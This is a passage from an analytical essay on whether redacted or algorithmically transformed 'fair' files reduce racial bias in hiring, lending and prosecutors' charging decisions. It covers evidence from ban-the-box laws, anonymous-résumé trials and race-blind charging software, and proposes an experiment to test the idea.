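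White applicants with a record gained substantially. Black applicants without one lost, because they could no longer show that their record was clean.

Agan and Starr think the best explanation is that employers overestimate racial differences in conviction rates, much like the loan officer in the model by Gillis and colleagues. Another result supports this. The applications also varied in whether the man had a high school diploma or a GED, an alternative certificate. A GED predicts a criminal record much better than race does, yet it made no difference to callbacks, even when employers could not see the applicant's record.

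The effect on actual employment is less certain. Doleac and Hansen (2020) compared places that adopted the laws at different times and estimated that the laws made young, low-skilled Black men 3.4 percentage points less likely to be employed. A working paper from the US Census Bureau, *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box* (2025), corrected errors in how they had coded the laws. One national survey still gave a similar estimate, but a much larger one no longer showed a significant effect, and the paper found no convincing reason for the difference.

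Because ban-the-box laws leave the protected attribute in view, they are a good guide to what may happen when a fair representation fails to hide that attribute, but a poor guide to what would happen if it were hidden completely. If a loan officer can still guess an applicant's race, and the algorithm has altered the applicant's income and debts so that they reveal less about the individual, the officer has more reason to fall back on stereotypes.

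### Hiding the name but not the record

France tried the opposite in 2009 and 2010, when its state employment agency invited firms with more than 50 employees to receive résumés without names, addresses, photographs, ages, genders or nationalities. *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon, 2015) evaluates the scheme. According to J-PAL's *Discrimination in Hiring and Anonymous CVs in France (CV Anonymes)*, 62% of the invited firms, 1,005 in all, agreed to take part. The researchers randomly assigned each job posting to anonymous or ordinary résumés and followed 1,268 applicants for 598 jobs.

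Minority candidates (immigrants, children of immigrants and residents of deprived neighbourhoods) did worse when their résumés were anonymous. The gap in interview rates between them and other candidates grew from 2.4 percentage points to 13, and the gap in hiring grew by 3.7 points. According to The Connexion's news report on the trial, *Anonymous CVs don't work*, a minority candidate's chance of an interview fell from one in ten to one in 22, while other candidates' chances rose from one in eight to one in six.

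The kind of firm that volunteered helps explain this. J-PAL's *Unintended effects of anonymous resumes* reports that, with ordinary résumés, these firms were twice as likely to interview minority candidates as the firms that declined. They also seem to have overlooked gaps in minority candidates' employment histories, where gaps were more common. An employer who sees an address in a poor suburb may blame a two-year gap on the local job market, but an anonymous résumé hides the address, so the gap looks like the candidate's own fault.

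The trial is therefore good evidence only about sympathetic employers. J-PAL notes that a compulsory scheme might have quite different effects. France passed a law in 2006 to make anonymous résumés compulsory but never enforced it, and the government abandoned the policy in 2015, partly because of this study.

Unlike the French trial, a Dutch study reported by Radboud University suggests that anonymous applications can help. It covered more than 7,000 applicants between 2015 and 2018. At first, those without a migration background were twice as likely to get an interview as those with one. Applications became anonymous from 2016, and later applicants also had to use a standard online form. The researchers saw convincing signs that the new procedures worked. But the study compared applicants over time, and the standard form may have contributed to the improvement. The form may even have reduced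 the kind of problem seen in the French trial, if it gave employers fewer unexplained gaps to interpret.

The French result is a reason to remove correlates of the attribute as well as the attribute itself. If an algorithm had altered employment histories so that gaps were equally common in both groups, anonymity could not have hurt minority candidates in this way, but employers would have been reading invented work histories.

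### Race-blind charging

The closest real counterpart to showing officials a fair file comes from American prosecutors, who decide whether to charge a suspect based largely on a police report. For *Blind Justice*, Chohlas-Wood, Nudell and colleagues (2021) wrote software that replaces racial cues in these reports with neutral labels, and tried it in a large district attorney's office. The software replaces mentions of race, hair and eye colour, names, street addresses and neighbourhoods. It also replaces police officers' names, since a prosecutor may remember where an officer works.

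A prosecutor first read the redacted report and recorded a preliminary decision. A day or two later, the same prosecutor read the complete file, including any photographs and video, and made the final decision. If the two decisions differed, the prosecutor had to explain why in writing.

Prosecutors charged 57% of the suspects whose cases went through a blind review and 52% of the others. The comparison was not fully random, because supervisors could reassign cases and prosecutors could skip the review. After adjusting for differences between the cases, Chohlas-Wood and colleagues estimated that a blind review multiplied the odds of a charge by 0.9, with a margin of error from 0.6 to 1.4. The rates by race were

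| | With blind review | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Black suspects | 52% | 56% |
| Hispanic suspects | 68% | 51% |
| White suspects | 55% | 49% |

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues call the differences generally small, although the 17-point difference for Hispanic suspects is not small. The effect of blinding on Hispanic suspects did not differ significantly from its effect on white suspects. With only about 400 blind reviews, the pilot could have missed a sizeable effect in either direction. The office also showed little sign of racial bias in the six years before the pilot, so blinding may have had no bias to correct.

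California has since made race-blind charging compulsory, through a law passed in 2022 that took effect in 2025. Prosecutors must make an initial charging decision from a report that omits names, explicit mentions of race or ethnicity, and descriptions of skin colour. A draft from the California Legislature mentioned both unconscious bias and public confidence, and cited Yolo County, where prosecutors had already adopted the practice.

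For *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026) asked the state's 58 counties in early 2025 how they were complying. Twenty-nine used bc2, a newer version of the software that relies on a language model. Seventeen used something else, five were not complying and seven did not reply. Prosecutors used bc2 to review at least 119,030 cases that year.

Nobody has yet published evidence on whether the law made charging fairer. Chohlas-Wood, Goel and Nyarko (2023) registered a randomised trial, also titled *Blind Justice*, which was planned to cover 49,000 cases at five sites. The researchers had finished a trial of race-blind charging by September 2026, but Walia and colleagues did not give its results.

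### Can the fair file replace the original?

In race-blind charging, prosecutors make a preliminary decision from the redacted file and a final one from the complete file, because software can't usefully redact a video of the suspect. In the pilot, they reversed 144 of 416 preliminary decisions (35%) after seeing the complete file. They dismissed 95 cases that they had meant to charge and charged 49 that they had meant to dismiss. The written explanation may discourage reversals that have to do with race, but it can't rule them out.

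Employers have the same problem. IZA World of Labor's *Anonymous job applications and hiring discrimination* warns that anonymous applications may only postpone discrimination until the interview. Similarly, a judge usually sees the defendant in court. Fair data can most plausibly replace the original when officials decide entirely on paper, as they do for many loans. For other decisions, an institution would need one official to decide from the file and another to meet the person.

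Prosecutors in the pilot also recommended charges in 68% of cases at the blind stage, but charged only 57% in the end. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues suggest that prosecutors may have been harsher without personal details, expected the full file to contain more incriminating evidence, or preferred "charge" when unsure to avoid having to explain a later switch from dismissal to charge. The first explanation would be a problem for fair representations, because a decision-maker using them could treat both groups equally but everyone more severely.

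Walia and colleagues worry that in a county where most suspects come from a disadvantaged group, a prosecutor who can't see race may picture every suspect as a member of that group. This would close the gap between groups by treating other suspects worse, without helping those in the disadvantaged group.

### Can people still infer race?

Wang and colleagues concede that the blurred faces they suggest as templates might reveal race to an anthropologist or a carefully trained model, and they rely on the adversary to remove any remaining information about race. But an adversary learns only from its training data, while a loan officer may know which employers, schools and shops are common in which community. The officer could therefore infer an applicant's race from the data even when the adversary cannot.

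The pilot of the prosecutors' software gives some idea of how well people can infer race from redacted reports. To check the redaction, a member of the research team read pairs of redacted reports and tried to identify which one involved a Black suspect. They were right about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A machine-learning model did better, with an AUC of 0.75, compared with 0.92 for a model given the full file. Even a model given only the alleged offence reached 0.63.

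Walia and colleagues repeated the exercise with 1,445 police reports from 36 states. A language model rated the racial clues in each report, such as names, addresses, clothing and cars, and a statistical model used these ratings to predict whether the arrested person was non-white. For each kind of redaction, the researchers then left out the clues it should remove. The AUCs below compare reports only with others from the same county.

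| Information available | AUC |
|---|---|
| Everything in the report | 0.821 |
| What remains after the redaction that California requires | 0.702 |
| What remains after bc2 also removes locations and more physical details | 0.627 |
| Only the offence, the county's demographics and basic features of the text | 0.529 |

The state's rules therefore leave quite a bit of racial information in the file. Removing the additional details eliminates about 43% of the racial information that remains above the level in the bottom row, and Walia and colleagues suggest that California consider requiring this.

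These figures may understate what prosecutors can infer. They assume perfect redaction, but bc2 left at least one legally prohibited detail in 3.3% of the reports in a separate test. An earlier version missed abbreviations such as "B/M" for a Black man, and the developers improved it after studying its errors. Prosecutors also get more practice than the team member in the pilot, who had learned the race of the people in only 15 redacted reports before starting. In the two-stage procedure, a prosecutor reads a redacted report and finds out who the suspect was a day or two later. Over several hundred cases, this gives the prosecutor many more chances to learn to guess race from redacted reports.

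Redaction could never satisfy the premise that nobody can infer race, because a prosecutor has to know the alleged offence, which is a clue to race. A fair representation could satisfy that premise only by altering the offence, which would defeat the purpose of the decision. In lending, by contrast, altering an applicant's income is at least conceivable.

### The price in accuracy

Hiding the attribute need not make decisions less accurate. CEPR's *What hiding applicant names reveals about discrimination in evaluations* (2025) reports that when reviewers of conference papers could not see who had submitted them, the gap in acceptance rates between students and senior researchers disappeared, and the reviewers' scores predicted later citations and publications just as well as when names were visible.

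Removing correlates is more expensive. Take the lender for whom 75 of 100 applicants in group A and 25 of 100 in group B have a steady job, and suppose again that 80% of people with a steady job would repay and 40% of the others. To make the job column independent of group, an algorithm could show 50 people in each group as having a steady job. It would mark 25 employed members of group A as jobless and 25 jobless members of group B as employed. If the officer approves everyone who appears to have a job, the results are

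| | Original files | Altered files |
|---|---|---|
| Approved from group A | 75 | 50 |
| Approved from group B | 25 | 50 |
| Borrowers who repay | 80% | 70% |
| Approval among those in A who would repay | 86% | 57% |
| Approval among those in B who would repay | 40% | 60% |
| False entries | 0 | 50 |

Altering the files brings demographic parity and nearly closes the opportunity gap, but the share of borrowers who repay falls by ten percentage points. It would fall by the same amount if a computer made the decisions using the altered data. An officer with altered files would also be less able than the child-welfare workers in Allegheny County to catch a faulty prediction, because an odd entry could be either an error or a correction.

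### Can applicants challenge an altered record?

The 50 false entries also cause trouble after the decision. Suppose the officer refuses an applicant from group A because she is wrongly listed as having no steady job, and she can prove that she has one. If the lender corrects her entry and approves her, it will have to do the same for the other 24 people in her position. The people in group B whose false entries helped them have no reason to appeal. The lender would end up approving 75 people from group A and 50 from group B, so a fair appeals process would bring back half of the original gap.

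The lender could refuse to hear appeals based on the true facts, but then applicants would have no meaningful way to contest a decision. It could also let a second officer hear appeals with the original file, but that would reintroduce the information the first officer was not supposed to have. Choosing a different target would not avoid the problem, because as long as each person either has a steady job or doesn't, equalising the two groups requires at least 50 false entries.

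Redacting a file is much easier to defend than transforming it. A reader who sees a label such as "Victim 1" knows that something is missing, and the facts that remain are true. bc2's developers also check that the language model has not rewritten the rest of the report, and by default the software rejects the output if more than 10% of the characters differ beyond the expected redactions. A suspect can dispute a specific sentence in the report, and the prosecutor's reasons will refer to things that the police wrote. An officer who reads a transformed file could honestly give reasons that are false about the applicant.

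### An experiment that would settle it

None of these studies gave decision-makers data that an algorithm had transformed to be fair. A direct test would use past defendants or borrowers whose outcomes researchers already know. It would randomly assign each participant to one of three versions of the files:

- the original;
- a redacted version, without race and the details that give it away;
- a transformed version, which also alters the facts that differ between groups.

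All participants would judge the same cases, and all except a comparison group would see the same predictions. The predictions would come from the transformed data so that they could not reveal what the files hide. Each participant would see only one version of the files, because someone who compared two could work out how the algorithm treats Black and white people. The comparison group would see the original files without predictions, which would show whether the predictions affect judgements of Black and white people differently in the first place.

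If the racial gap in decisions shrinks with the redacted files, participants were probably responding to race itself. If it shrinks only with the transformed files, they were responding to the record, or to clues that redaction had missed. Researchers could separate these possibilities by paying participants to guess each person's race after making all their decisions. Some participants should study several hundred labelled examples before guessing, since officials would gain this kind of experience on the job.

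Equal approval rates would not be enough to justify using the transformed files, because independence guarantees equal rates even if the decisions are poor. The researchers would also have to compare accuracy, and approval rates among people who later repaid or complied. They could insert a few wrong predictions to see whether participants with transformed files still catch the errors. Participants should also give written reasons for their decisions, so that the researchers could check them against the original records.

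The finished charging trial may answer part of the question, since it was designed to compare the usual procedure with one in which prosecutors first see a redacted report. But the design did not include a model's prediction or transformed data, and prosecutors were to see the full file before making the final decision.

Officials would be better participants than online workers, and researchers can recruit them. In Robertson, Baughman and Wright's *Race and Class*, prosecutors made charging decisions about invented cases that came in five versions, one of which omitted race and class. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues report that this experiment produced no evidence of racial bias.

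The number of decisions would have to be large. The planners of the charging trial calculated that 49,000 cases would give them an 81% chance of detecting a 90% reduction in a racial gap of 2.75 percentage points. If each participant decided 25 cases, comparing two versions would take almost 2,000 participants. An experiment that used the same cases in every version could use fewer participants, because differences between the cases would cancel out.
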